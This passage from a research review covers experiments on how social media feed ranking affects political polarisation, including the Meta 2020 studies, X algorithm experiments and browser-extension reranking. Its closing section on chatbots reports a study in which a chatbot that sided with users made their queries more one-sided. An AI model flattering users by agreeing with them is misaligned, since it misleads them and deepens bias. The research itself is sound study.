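González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, repeated the funnel analysis for 208 million American adults around the 2020 election. They measured how separate liberal and conservative audiences were at three stages: the news people could have seen, the news Facebook showed them, and the news they engaged with. Segregation was high and rose at each stage. The researchers also found a large set of sources with almost entirely conservative audiences. This set had no equivalent on the left and contained most of the misinformation.

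Segregation was much higher for individual links than for whole websites (domains), because a website's average hides differences in what people read or watch there. Braghieri and colleagues also found this.

The choice between links and domains also affects whether the algorithm appears to be responsible for segregation. Messing (2023) pointed out in a letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, that ranking increased segregation when measured by domain but made no meaningful difference overall when measured by link. Suppose conservatives could see 50 links to a website that only conservatives read and 50 to conservative YouTube videos, and liberals could see the liberal equivalents. The isolation index is 0.5 by domain, because YouTube's audience looks evenly mixed, and 1 by link. If Facebook then shows everyone half as many YouTube links, perhaps because it prefers videos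 uploaded to Facebook, the domain-level index rises to 0.67 and the link-level index stays at 1. Ranking would seem to have increased segregation by domain, even though it ignored politics.

González-Bailón and Lazer replied that the overall average hides effects in opposite directions. Ranking increased segregation in links posted by friends and Pages, and among people with a strong interest in politics, but greatly reduced it in links posted in groups. Messing had mentioned most of these patterns but considered them slight. Both sides therefore agree on much of the data. The link-level results don't support a general claim that Facebook's ranking separated liberals from conservatives in 2020, but they leave open whether it did so among people with a strong interest in politics.

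Messing, a former Facebook employee, also compared the results with the 2015 study. By 2020, liberals seemed to be seeing far more cross-cutting news than before, and conservatives less.

### Changing the feed for three months

González-Bailón and colleagues' study was part of the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, a collaboration between academics and employees of Meta, which owns both platforms. The project also ran experiments on users who had agreed to take part. Most of these experiments ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020.

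In the best-known experiment, described in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a random share of users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they saw about 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content. They also saw more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

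Messing notes that Facebook's ranking increased the share of content from both like-minded and opposing sources, at the expense of sources in the middle. This differs from a filter bubble. Milli and colleagues' Twitter recordings from 2023 also showed that ranking added tweets from the opposing side. After three months, Facebook and Instagram users with chronological feeds did not differ significantly from those with ranked feeds in affective polarization, positions on political issues or political knowledge.

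*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the echo chamber idea more directly. The researchers first described the feeds of all American adults who used Facebook at least monthly, about 231 million people. Facebook's software estimated each user's politics on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and the researchers scored Pages and groups by their audiences' politics. Sources at 0.4 or below counted as liberal, and those at 0.6 or above as conservative.

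The median user got 50.4% of their feed from like-minded sources and 14.7% from opposing ones. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources. Political content made up only 6.9% of the median user's feed, so much of the like-minded material was probably non-political, such as holiday photographs from friends who voted the same way. These figures describe the feed after ranking, so they don't separate the algorithm's effect from the user's choice of friends.

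The researchers then lowered the ranking of everything from like-minded sources for half of 23,377 participants. The average feeds changed as follows:

| Source of content | Usual feed | Altered feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Opposing | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

People with the altered feed saw 92 like-minded posts on a typical day instead of 143. They also saw slightly less uncivil content and slightly less from sources that had repeatedly posted misinformation. Their own choices partly offset the change in ranking, because they engaged with a larger proportion of the like-minded posts that remained and a smaller proportion of the opposing posts they saw.

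None of the eight main measures of attitudes, including affective polarization, extremity of views and belief in false claims, changed detectably. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 of zero. If the gap in warmth towards the two parties had a standard deviation of 30 points on a 100-point scale, 0.12 would be 3.6 points. None of the 272 subgroup tests showed a significant effect, including those on people who had seen the most like-minded content beforehand.

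This is good evidence that a moderate reduction in like-minded content had little effect on these people during the campaign, but it is weaker evidence about echo chambers in general. Even the altered feed contained more like-minded than opposing content, and for ethical reasons the researchers did not test making feeds more one-sided. They acknowledge that an increase in like-minded content could polarise people even though a decrease did not depolarise them.

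### Later results from the same project

A third experiment published in 2023 removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. Participants saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. They also knew less about the news, because more of the reshared content came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. Their polarisation did not change. Changing a feed's ranking or content can therefore have measurable effects without shifting political attitudes.

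In an April 2025 working paper listed in CSMaP's *US 2020 Election Study*, people who gave up Facebook for the six weeks before the election reported an improvement of 0.060 standard deviations in an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with people who gave it up for one week. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.041. Because participants gave up the whole service, the result can't be attributed to personalisation.

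Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed political ads from some users' feeds for the last six weeks of the campaign. Removing them had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation or turnout. Campaigns had aimed most of their presidential ads at their own supporters, many of whom had probably already made up their minds.

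In the newest release, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) reduced how much participants saw from sources that Meta's fact-checking partners had repeatedly caught posting falsehoods. The reduction of about 70% again had no measurable effect on attitudes or beliefs. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu points out that this removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day.

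Exposure to untrustworthy sources was very uneven. They supplied 1.1% of the median Facebook user's feed, but 23% of users, or 53 million accounts, received almost 80% of the content from these sources. For the most exposed 2.5% of users, these sources supplied about 60% of the political and social content they saw from Pages and groups. Removing content from untrustworthy sources did not measurably change the beliefs of heavily exposed participants either, though the estimates for them are less precise. These figures cover only sources that fact-checkers had caught publishing false material at least twice, so the true amount of false material was probably higher.

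### The emergency changes

Guess and colleagues' comparison depends on what the ranked feed was like in late 2020. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that it was far from ordinary. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. These changes altered the control group's feed during the experiment, and Guess and colleagues' paper did not report them.

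Bagchi and colleagues used separate Facebook data to count views of news links from more than a thousand outlets. After election day, untrustworthy outlets' share of those views fell by about 24%. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues concluded that a considerable part of this difference may have come from the temporary changes, and that readers could wrongly believe that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation.

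A rough calculation suggests that the changes explain some of the gap but not all of it. Over the 91-day experiment, the share of content from untrustworthy sources in the ranked feed averaged 59% of the share in the chronological feed, a gap of 41%. Election day fell 40 days into the experiment. If the changes cut the ranked feed's share by 24% for the remaining 51 days, without them it would have averaged about 68% of the chronological feed's share, a gap of 32%. This calculation treats the two teams' measures as interchangeable, but one counted links to poorly rated news outlets and the other counted all content from sources with repeated violations. Bagchi and colleagues also note that a surge in false election stories could have hidden part of the changes' effect, in which case the true reduction was larger than 24%.

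Guess and colleagues had warned that their results might differ if something other than a chronological feed replaced the usual ranking. That doesn't fully answer the criticism, which is about changes to the usual ranking itself. In the project's defence, González-Bailón and colleagues published a timeline of interventions. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) cites that timeline for several changes to the feed algorithm between 29 September and 21 October 2020. But this means the control group's feed was also changing before the election, so the first 40 days are not a clean baseline either.

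The dispute affects the finding about exposure more than the finding about attitudes. People with the chronological feed saw much more untrustworthy content than people with the cleaned-up ranked feed, but did not become measurably more polarised. But the experiment can't show whether people would have become less polarised if they had switched away from Facebook's usual algorithm, which may have promoted more inflammatory posts.

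*Science*, which had published the study, also published the criticism, along with an editorial by its editors Thorp and Vinson (2024), *Context matters in social media*. The editors wanted to make the limits of the original conclusions more prominent, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report reposted on Slashdot as *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

### Three months, one user at a time

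Most participants had used Facebook for years before the experiments, so it may already have affected their politics in ways that three months with a different feed might not undo. Nyhan and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that the results did not vary with people's age or how long ago they had joined. This is only partly reassuring, since people who joined recently may have spent years on other social networks. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested on X whether switching an algorithm off reverses the effects of switching it on.

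An effect too small to detect in three months could also add up over years. In Nyhan and colleagues' study, the smallest detectable change in affective polarization was 0.019 standard deviations. A change of 0.01 standard deviations every three months would have gone undetected, but it would reach 0.4 after ten years if none of it faded. Because persuasion usually fades, 0.4 is an upper limit for an effect of this size, and a short experiment can't measure how much would remain.

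Even a longer experiment would change only the participants' feeds. Suppose Maria writes angry posts because Facebook's ranking has brought them attention. If Tom joins the experiment and gets a chronological feed, he still sees those posts. Politicians and newspapers also keep writing for the ranked feeds that most people use. Comparing Tom with someone who has a ranked feed therefore misses any influence that the algorithm has on both of them.

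*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials are poorly suited to questions about society-wide polarisation. They can still answer the narrower but useful question of whether a chronological feed is likely to change an individual user's views. To study the wider effect, a platform could change the feeds of whole towns or groups of friends and compare them with others. The estimates would be less precise because there are far fewer towns than users. Posts from outside each town or group would also still reach its members.

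### Research by permission

Only Meta could have run these experiments on its feeds at this scale, and it decided who could work with it. But under its agreement with the academics, Meta could reject a proposed study only if the study was illegal, impractical or a threat to privacy. It could not block publication, and the lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text. They received no money from the company. They also registered their plans publicly before they had the data, which makes it harder to drop an inconvenient result. Messing, who had advocated this kind of collaboration while at Facebook, wanted registration partly as a defence against interference by the company's communications and policy staff.

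These rules do much to protect the analysis, but they can't give outsiders independent access to the data. Meta's software classified which users were conservative and which posts were political. In the newest study, 12 of the 30 authors are current or former Meta employees. According to the UTS article, the project's independent evaluator, Michael Wagner, called the arrangement "independence by permission" and warned against using it as a model. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) nevertheless quoted Wagner's summary of the findings and stressed that the researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence".

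Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that the agreement could not stop a company from improving its feed while it knows that someone is studying it, because researchers register their plans in advance but platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. They present no evidence that Meta made the 2020 changes because of the study, and the election was a sufficient reason to make them. Their criticism also relied on a dataset that Meta had supplied and had not updated since 2022.

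Publication has been slow. About a year after the first four papers came out, Tech Policy Press' *The politics of social media research* complained that only one more of the promised 16 had followed. The study of untrustworthy sources appeared in July 2026, more than five and a half years after the experiment ended. By then Facebook and Instagram were showing people far more posts from accounts they did not follow. Meta had also ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, so it could no longer identify untrustworthy sources there as the experiment required.

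## Independent field experiments: changing real feeds without the platform's help

Researchers can change what people see in their feeds without the platform's help in three ways. They can use a plug-in to alter the feed in the user's browser, pay people to use a setting the platform already offers, or invite people to use an imitation of the platform. In 2022, Knott and colleagues concluded that the best methods for studying a recommender's effects were available only inside the companies. Since 2025, however, teams using each of these three methods have published large experiments that needed no platform's permission. Some found political effects, whereas the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found none.

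### Changing a feed inside the browser

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, explain the technique and supply code for it. Suppose Tom has installed the researchers' browser extension and opens X on his computer. The page requests posts from X's servers and gets about 35 back. Normally it would display them at once, but code that the extension has added to the page intercepts the reply and holds it. The extension sends the posts to the researchers' server, where a classifier or language model scores each one, for example for hostility towards a political party. The server reorders the posts, and may remove some or add others, then returns the list to the extension, which passes it to the page. The page displays the altered list as if it had come straight from X. While Tom scrolls, the page fetches the next batch in the background, so he notices a wait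 only at the start.

That wait could annoy people or make them suspicious. In an experiment on X with 1,256 people, the wait averaged about three seconds, and only 24 participants mentioned noticing it. Piccardi and colleagues recommend sending the control group's posts through the same process and returning them unchanged, so that both groups wait equally long.

The extension can work only with the posts the platform sends, and X selects 35 from thousands of candidates. Researchers can easily move a post down, but they can promote a calm post only if the batch contains one, and a ranking based on engagement may have left few. To get more posts, they can make the extension scroll ahead or copy in posts from elsewhere, such as other participants' feeds. Inventing posts is riskier, because a share button that doesn't work could reveal the experiment to participants.

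Paying people to change a setting is simpler and also covers their phones. But researchers can then compare only the feeds the platform offers, and they rely on participants to keep the setting as agreed. An imitation site gives researchers full control over what everyone sees, but it takes people out of their own feeds and makes it obvious that they are in an experiment.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

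In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic For You feed, which is the default, or the chronological Following feed for about seven weeks. The participants, recruited through the polling company YouGov in the summer of 2023, were Americans who used X at least several times a month. Before the experiment, 76% used For You and 24% had chosen Following. The researchers paid $2.50 to those who stayed with their assigned feed and took a second survey, and 4,965 people finished. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those who let an extension check their setting, 89% were on the assigned feed.

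Because people started from different settings, this was effectively two experiments. The researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed, and the effect of switching it off among the 3,759 who started with the algorithm. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, and positive numbers for attitudes mean a more conservative or pro-Kremlin position.

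| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| All attitudes to policy and current news | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Investigations into Donald Trump | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| War in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |

Apart from partisanship and affective polarization, every effect of switching on was statistically significant. None of the effects of switching off was.

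A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Of the people who switched to the algorithmic feed, 25% considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed with the chronological feed. People did not change parties or come to dislike the other party more. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that opinions on current events are easier to change than party loyalty, which would help explain why experiments that mainly measured polarisation found no effect.

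### A slanted feed that was not a bubble

Several hundred participants also ran an extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds, algorithmic and chronological. After adjusting for differences between users, Gauthier and colleagues found that posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed. Posts from political activists appeared 27% more often and posts from entertainment accounts 21% more often. The average post in the algorithmic feed had about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed.

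The algorithm also raised the conservative share of political posts for both political groups:

| Users | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 5.4% | 9.3% |
| Republicans and Independents | 52.4% | 54.2% |

Ranking raised the share of conservative posts that Democrats saw, whereas a filter bubble would have lowered it. If each group's average is treated as a single feed, the entropy of the split between liberal and conservative posts rises from 0.30 to 0.45 bits for Democrats and stays just below its maximum of 1 for the others. The gap between the two groups shrinks from 47 to 45 percentage points. By these measures, ranking made political content slightly more varied for Democrats and slightly more similar across the two groups, while shifting both groups' feeds to the right.

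There were two exceptions. The algorithm favoured activists from the user's own side in both groups, and it removed more than half of the posts from news organisations, a kind of narrowing that a left-right measure can't detect.

The Democrats' feeds changed the most proportionally, but their opinions hardly changed. The shift in opinion came from Republicans and Independents, which suggests that the conservative posts mainly affected people who were already open to them. However, the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

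X may not have intended to favour conservatives. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promotes whatever engages people, which in the United States in 2023 happened to be more conservative. In another country, the same software might favour the left. The experiment can't show whether the preference was deliberate, because it measured the feed's content and not the reasons for it. The results also describe X in 2023, before its ranking changed in 2026.

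### Why did switching off do nothing?

If switching the algorithm off reversed the effect of switching it on, attitudes should have moved about 0.12 standard deviations to the left. The estimated shift was 0.02 to the right, with a margin of error of about 0.05, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap from the expected shift.

Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm's influence persists through the accounts people follow. The algorithm shows users posts from accounts they don't follow, and they then follow some of those accounts. Posts from these accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so turning the algorithm off doesn't remove them. Among participants who started with the chronological feed and shared their lists of followed accounts, 11.7% of those who had switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who had not.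 Posts by conservative accounts were also about 60% more common in the chronological feeds of people who had switched, though this estimate comes from a small group. Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts people followed.

These new follows probably can't explain the whole shift in opinion. If only the additional 3.7% of people who followed a conservative account had changed their views, each would have had to move by more than three standard deviations to produce an average shift of 0.12. Some people who already followed conservative accounts may have followed more of them. Still, much of the effect probably came directly from the posts the algorithm showed, and the follows are more useful for explaining why it might last.

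The asymmetry may instead reflect differences between the two groups, since people who started with the chronological feed had actively chosen it. They were slightly older and better educated than the others, and used X more for news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured. For example, someone who wants control over their feed may react differently to a sudden supply of political posts from strangers. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

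The claim that the algorithm's effects persist is also based on a comparison of two different groups, because the experiment didn't switch the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. A more direct test would be to give users of the chronological feed the algorithm for seven weeks, switch it off and survey them again some months later.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism could explain why Meta's users didn't change their views when they lost the ranked feed in 2020. This explanation may fit Facebook less well, though, because its ranked feed gave users fewer chances to come across strangers then.

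### Removing and adding hostile posts

Switching between two feeds changes many things at once, including topics, sources and tone. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from the summer of 2024 that used an extension on X to change only one thing. The final version of the paper appeared in *Science* in 2025.

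A language model checked every political post for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four features counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the experiment changed their feeds.

The researchers ran two experiments side by side, each with a control group. In the first, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the treated participants' feeds. In the second, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Both had three days of normal use followed by seven days of altered feeds. Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

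| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |

The intervals are wide, and either effect alone could be close to zero. The two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, which is more convincing than either result alone. Oddly, a 23% increase had about as much effect as a 91% cut. Perhaps posts that agree with the reader's politics are more influential than the average hostile post, or the estimates may be too imprecise to show the difference.

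Short surveys inside the feed also showed changes in mood. People shown fewer hostile posts rated their anger about five points lower and their sadness nearly four points lower on a 100-point scale. People shown more hostile posts reported increases of about the same size. After the experiment, Piccardi and colleagues could no longer detect any difference in emotions. Rates of likes and reposts did not change significantly in either experiment.

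These results concern the tone of posts about political opponents, not how many viewpoints a feed contains. Two feeds can have the same balance of left-wing and right-wing posts while one is full of abuse. This fits Milli and colleagues' finding that X's ranking in 2023 showed people more posts from the opposing side but made them feel slightly worse about that side.

The sample was favourable for finding an effect. All participants identified as Democrats or Republicans, and the team excluded about a quarter of the people it screened because politics made up less than 5% of their feeds. Participants also agreed to use X every day, and only in a browser. The final survey came the day after the experiment, so it can't show how long the change in feelings lasted.

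### Five new rankings on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X at once, and ran it for six months around the 2024 presidential election. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three entries and added two of their own. "Prosocial" here refers to content that might improve relations between groups. The table shows each algorithm's effect on an index of affective polarization, in standard deviations.

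| Ranking | What it did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | Not significant |
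| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources with varied politics | −0.044 |

Across all five rankings, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points on the 100-point thermometer. It shrank partly because treated participants felt cooler towards their own side, which counts as less affective polarization, though most people wouldn't think of it as reconciliation.

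Stray and colleagues found no significant effects on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other party or support for political violence. People spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, such as fewer meaningful connections or more content that upset them. Most of this came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which inserted posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow, possibly in place of posts they valued. One of these rankings was also among the two most effective at reducing polarization.

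The experiment doesn't settle whether variety or civility matters more. Add News brought in more varied sources and worked, but two other rankings that brought in material from across the political divide had no clear effect. Moving bridging posts up had a significant effect only when the ranking also moved toxic posts down, but the difference between the bridging rankings with and without that change was not significant. Stray and colleagues plan to report the toxicity of what people saw in a companion study. Until then, it is unclear whether the added news helped by broadening the feed or by making toxic posts a smaller share of it.

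### Tests of variety itself

Two smaller designs changed the range of viewpoints directly. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes four experiments with 8,883 Americans between 2021 and 2024, on a website the researchers built to resemble YouTube. In the first three, people watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more. After each video, the site offered four real YouTube videos on the same subject. The "balanced" version offered two from each side, while the "slanted" version offered three that agreed with the video just watched and one that didn't.

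Slanted recommendations narrowed what people watched. Compared with balanced recommendations, they raised the share of liberal videos watched by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. Picking videos at random would have produced a shift of about 12 points, because the slanted lists contained more videos from one side. In every group of liberals and conservatives, people also chose their own side's videos 4 to 5 points more often than if they had picked at random. Both the supply of videos and viewers' choices contributed, and the researchers could measure the two separately, which is not usually possible.

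Opinions barely changed. Two comparisons in the third experiment showed shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, both towards the conservative position, but most of the others showed no detectable change. Some persuasion was possible, since moderates who started with a conservative video and then got slanted recommendations ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or grew more extreme. The increasingly extreme sequence had no additional effect on their views.

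This is fairly good evidence that one evening of one-sided videos doesn't radicalise ordinary viewers, but much weaker evidence about years of watching YouTube. The sessions averaged 23 minutes, the recommendations didn't adapt to anyone's viewing history, and "slanted" meant just one more like-minded video out of four. The researchers also note that they could have missed a strong effect on a small, susceptible group.

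People can also change a recommender themselves, if it lets them. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, tested this with 102 Americans in autumn 2021. Everyone used a political news recommender that started from their answers to a questionnaire and learned from their votes on 30 articles. Half could also see what the software had inferred about their politics and interests, and correct it with sliders.

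On a scale from 0 (centrist) to 2 (extreme left or right), the recommendations became less extreme by 0.20 for people with sliders and by 0.08 for people without, but the difference between the two changes was not significant. People whose recommendations began at the extremes moved them towards the centre, while those who began with milder articles tended to move theirs towards the extremes.

The variety of political positions fell by almost the same amount in both groups, by 0.17 with sliders and 0.16 without, on a scale from 0 to 1. A reading list can become less extreme and less varied at the same time. For example, a list with five far-left and five far-right articles has an extremeness score of 2 and a variety score of 0.43, and both scores drop to zero if the reader replaces all the articles with centrist ones. Liu and colleagues also found that the sliders made people more aware of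 how one-sided their recommendations were. But if people use such controls mainly to get closer to what they like, this awareness won't necessarily broaden what they read. Each of the smaller comparisons had about 17 people, so the details are uncertain.

The most direct test of the filter bubble would remove personalisation from a real feed and change nothing else. *The Personalization Experiment*, a project at MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, comes close. Its extension replaces some of a user's personalised YouTube recommendations with generic ones and records which videos the user clicks and their positions in the list. Over a long period, this could show whether people with fewer personalised suggestions choose a wider range of videos. The project's website describes the design but gives no results.

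### Small effects and missing phones

An effect of 0.027 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 51st. Stray and colleagues instead note that affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.6 points a year, so a 1.5-point fall would undo two and a half years of the increase. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison makes the effect sound larger than it would feel to anyone, and it reflects how slowly polarization has risen as much as the size of the effect.

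The effect is also near the limit of what the experiment could detect. The team had registered ten main outcomes, and even if none had changed, there would be a 40% chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level, assuming the tests were independent. In favour of the result, all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction, and the effect is close in size to what Piccardi and colleagues found on X.

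Stray and colleagues lost many participants. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and entered the analysis, and 3,739 answered the final survey. They found no sign that people dropped out more under one ranking than another, so the comparison between groups is probably fair, but the people who remained may still differ from those who left.

The extension changed feeds only on computers, although most people use social media mainly on phones. Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media browsing on a desktop. Someone who did 40% of their browsing there would see the new ranking 40% of the time and the platform's own ranking the rest of the time. If the effect grows in proportion to exposure, changing that person's phone feeds too would multiply it by 2.5, from 0.027 to about 0.07. That is still small, and nobody knows whether the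 effect is proportional. The extension also did not move most videos and pictures without captions, because its classifiers worked only on text. A similar extension would have little text to classify on TikTok.

Asking participants to use only the browser, as Piccardi and colleagues did, avoids the mixture but changes people's habits. Paying participants to change a setting avoids both problems, which may be one reason Gauthier and colleagues found a larger effect. The studies also measured different things. Gauthier and colleagues found an effect on opinions about policy and the news but none on affective polarization, the only outcome that changed in the two extension studies.

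### How ranking changes what people post

Like the experiments on Meta's platforms, these changed only the participants' own feeds, while everyone else kept posting under the normal ranking. Clementson argues in the commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (19 November 2026) that such experiments miss an important effect. Ranking gives some messages a larger audience, people who post learn what works, and over time this changes the supply of information for everyone. Ranking could therefore seriously harm the whole system even if its effects on individual readers are small.

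This may be the biggest gap in the experimental evidence. Clementson's commentary gives a reason to look for the effect but does not measure it.

Stray and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that their rankings would do more good if a platform adopted them. They expect that politicians and journalists would then have a reason to write more constructively, and that users who became less polarised would share less polarising posts. That could happen, but people might also learn to write whatever the classifier scores highly. The team had to drop a classifier for "nuance" because it mostly responded to the length of a comment, so on a platform that used it, the easiest way to raise a comment's score would have been to make it longer.

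An extension can't test this, since it would have to change the feeds of whole communities at once. A government could do that by changing the default. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that in September 2026 the Australian government was going ahead with a plan to make ranking algorithms opt-in, so that people would get a chronological feed unless they asked for something else.

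The evidence gives little reason to expect that switching off the algorithm would quickly change the political views of existing users. It had no detectable effect on those views after seven weeks on X in 2023, or after three months on Facebook and Instagram in 2020. People who join later might benefit more, because no algorithm would have influenced whom they follow. But nobody has tested this, and Gauthier and colleagues studied only active users.

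A chronological feed would probably change what people see sooner than what they think. On X in 2023, news organisations supplied 27% of posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one. On Facebook in 2020, however, the chronological feed also contained more material from untrustworthy sources than the algorithmic one. The more successful extension experiments singled out hostile posts, which a chronological feed doesn't do.

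The effect of the change would depend largely on how many people switched the ranking back on. About three-quarters of the participants in the X experiment had been using the default feed, so the choice of default could matter a lot. Hutchinson notes that, according to platforms, people claim to prefer feeds without an algorithm but use them less. If most Australians kept the new default, researchers could finally test the argument about supply by comparing what Australian politicians and news outlets posted before and after the change. The comparison would be imperfect, because Australians who post for an international audience would still be writing for ranked feeds abroad.

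## AI chatbots and generated answers as a new kind of personalised information

A chronological feed can serve as a baseline because its posts exist before anyone ranks them, but a chatbot's answer has no such baseline. Language models can also imitate users or rerank posts, but a chatbot such as ChatGPT writes new text for each question, as does the AI Overview that Google places above many of its search results. In 2018, Bodo and colleagues foresaw this shift from choosing content for an individual to creating it for them.

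Suppose Maria and Tom both want to know whether their town should build a tram line. If they searched a news site, researchers could list the articles it showed each of them and count the overlap. Counting shared sentences works less well for chatbot answers, because two answers can make the same case in different words or differ only in one important sentence. Researchers therefore compare things they can count, such as the sources an answer cites or the products it recommends, and ask people or software to judge how similar or slanted the texts are.

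A chatbot's answer depends on how the user words the question, and it may also depend on earlier conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) describes two ways ChatGPT forms memories. Users can ask it to remember something, or it can store details that look useful without being asked. If a user mentioned her bicycle in March, that could affect the answer she gets to a question about trams in June.

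A summary can also leave out most of what a source contains. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) estimated how well each cited source supported the statements in an answer. In Google's AI Overviews, forums and social media scored 22 percentage points below the average for sources in the same answer. An answer that lists Reddit as a source may therefore contain very little from Reddit. Using little from such sources may be sensible, but listing them makes the answer look more varied than it is.

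### One-sided questions

In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, an early experiment on what people ask, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) had 115 Americans look up a disputed subject, such as universal health care, and write a short essay. Some used a conventional search engine and others used a chatbot built on GPT-4, with or without links to its sources. For each subject, all the systems drew on the same 47 documents, of which 18 were in favour, 20 against and 9 neutral.

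The researchers measured bias as the share of a person's queries that favoured their existing view minus the share that went against it. The average was 1.5 percentage points with the search engine, 15.0 with the chatbot and 16.2 with the chatbot that gave links. People made only three or four queries each, so the difference is about half a query per person. Opinions did not change significantly, and the chatbot users' essays were no more one-sided than the others. However, when everyone then read two new articles, the chatbot users favoured the one they agreed with by a wider margin.

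Part of the difference may come from how people phrase their queries. Typing "sanctuary cities funding" into a search engine reveals no opinion, while a full sentence often does. The search engine users could still be selective when choosing what to open, and on average they opened 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that didn't. With a chatbot, some of that selection may happen earlier, when people write their question.

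In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave some people a chatbot that took their side. Their bias score was 42.9 points, compared with 15.6 for people with a neutral chatbot. The score was only slightly lower, at 12.3, for people whose chatbot argued against them. People with the agreeable chatbot also moved slightly further towards their original opinion, though the difference from the neutral group was not quite statistically significant. This resembles the feedback loop in a feed, with questions in place of clicks, so it matters whether real chatbots tend to agree with their users.

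### Does the answer depend on who asks?

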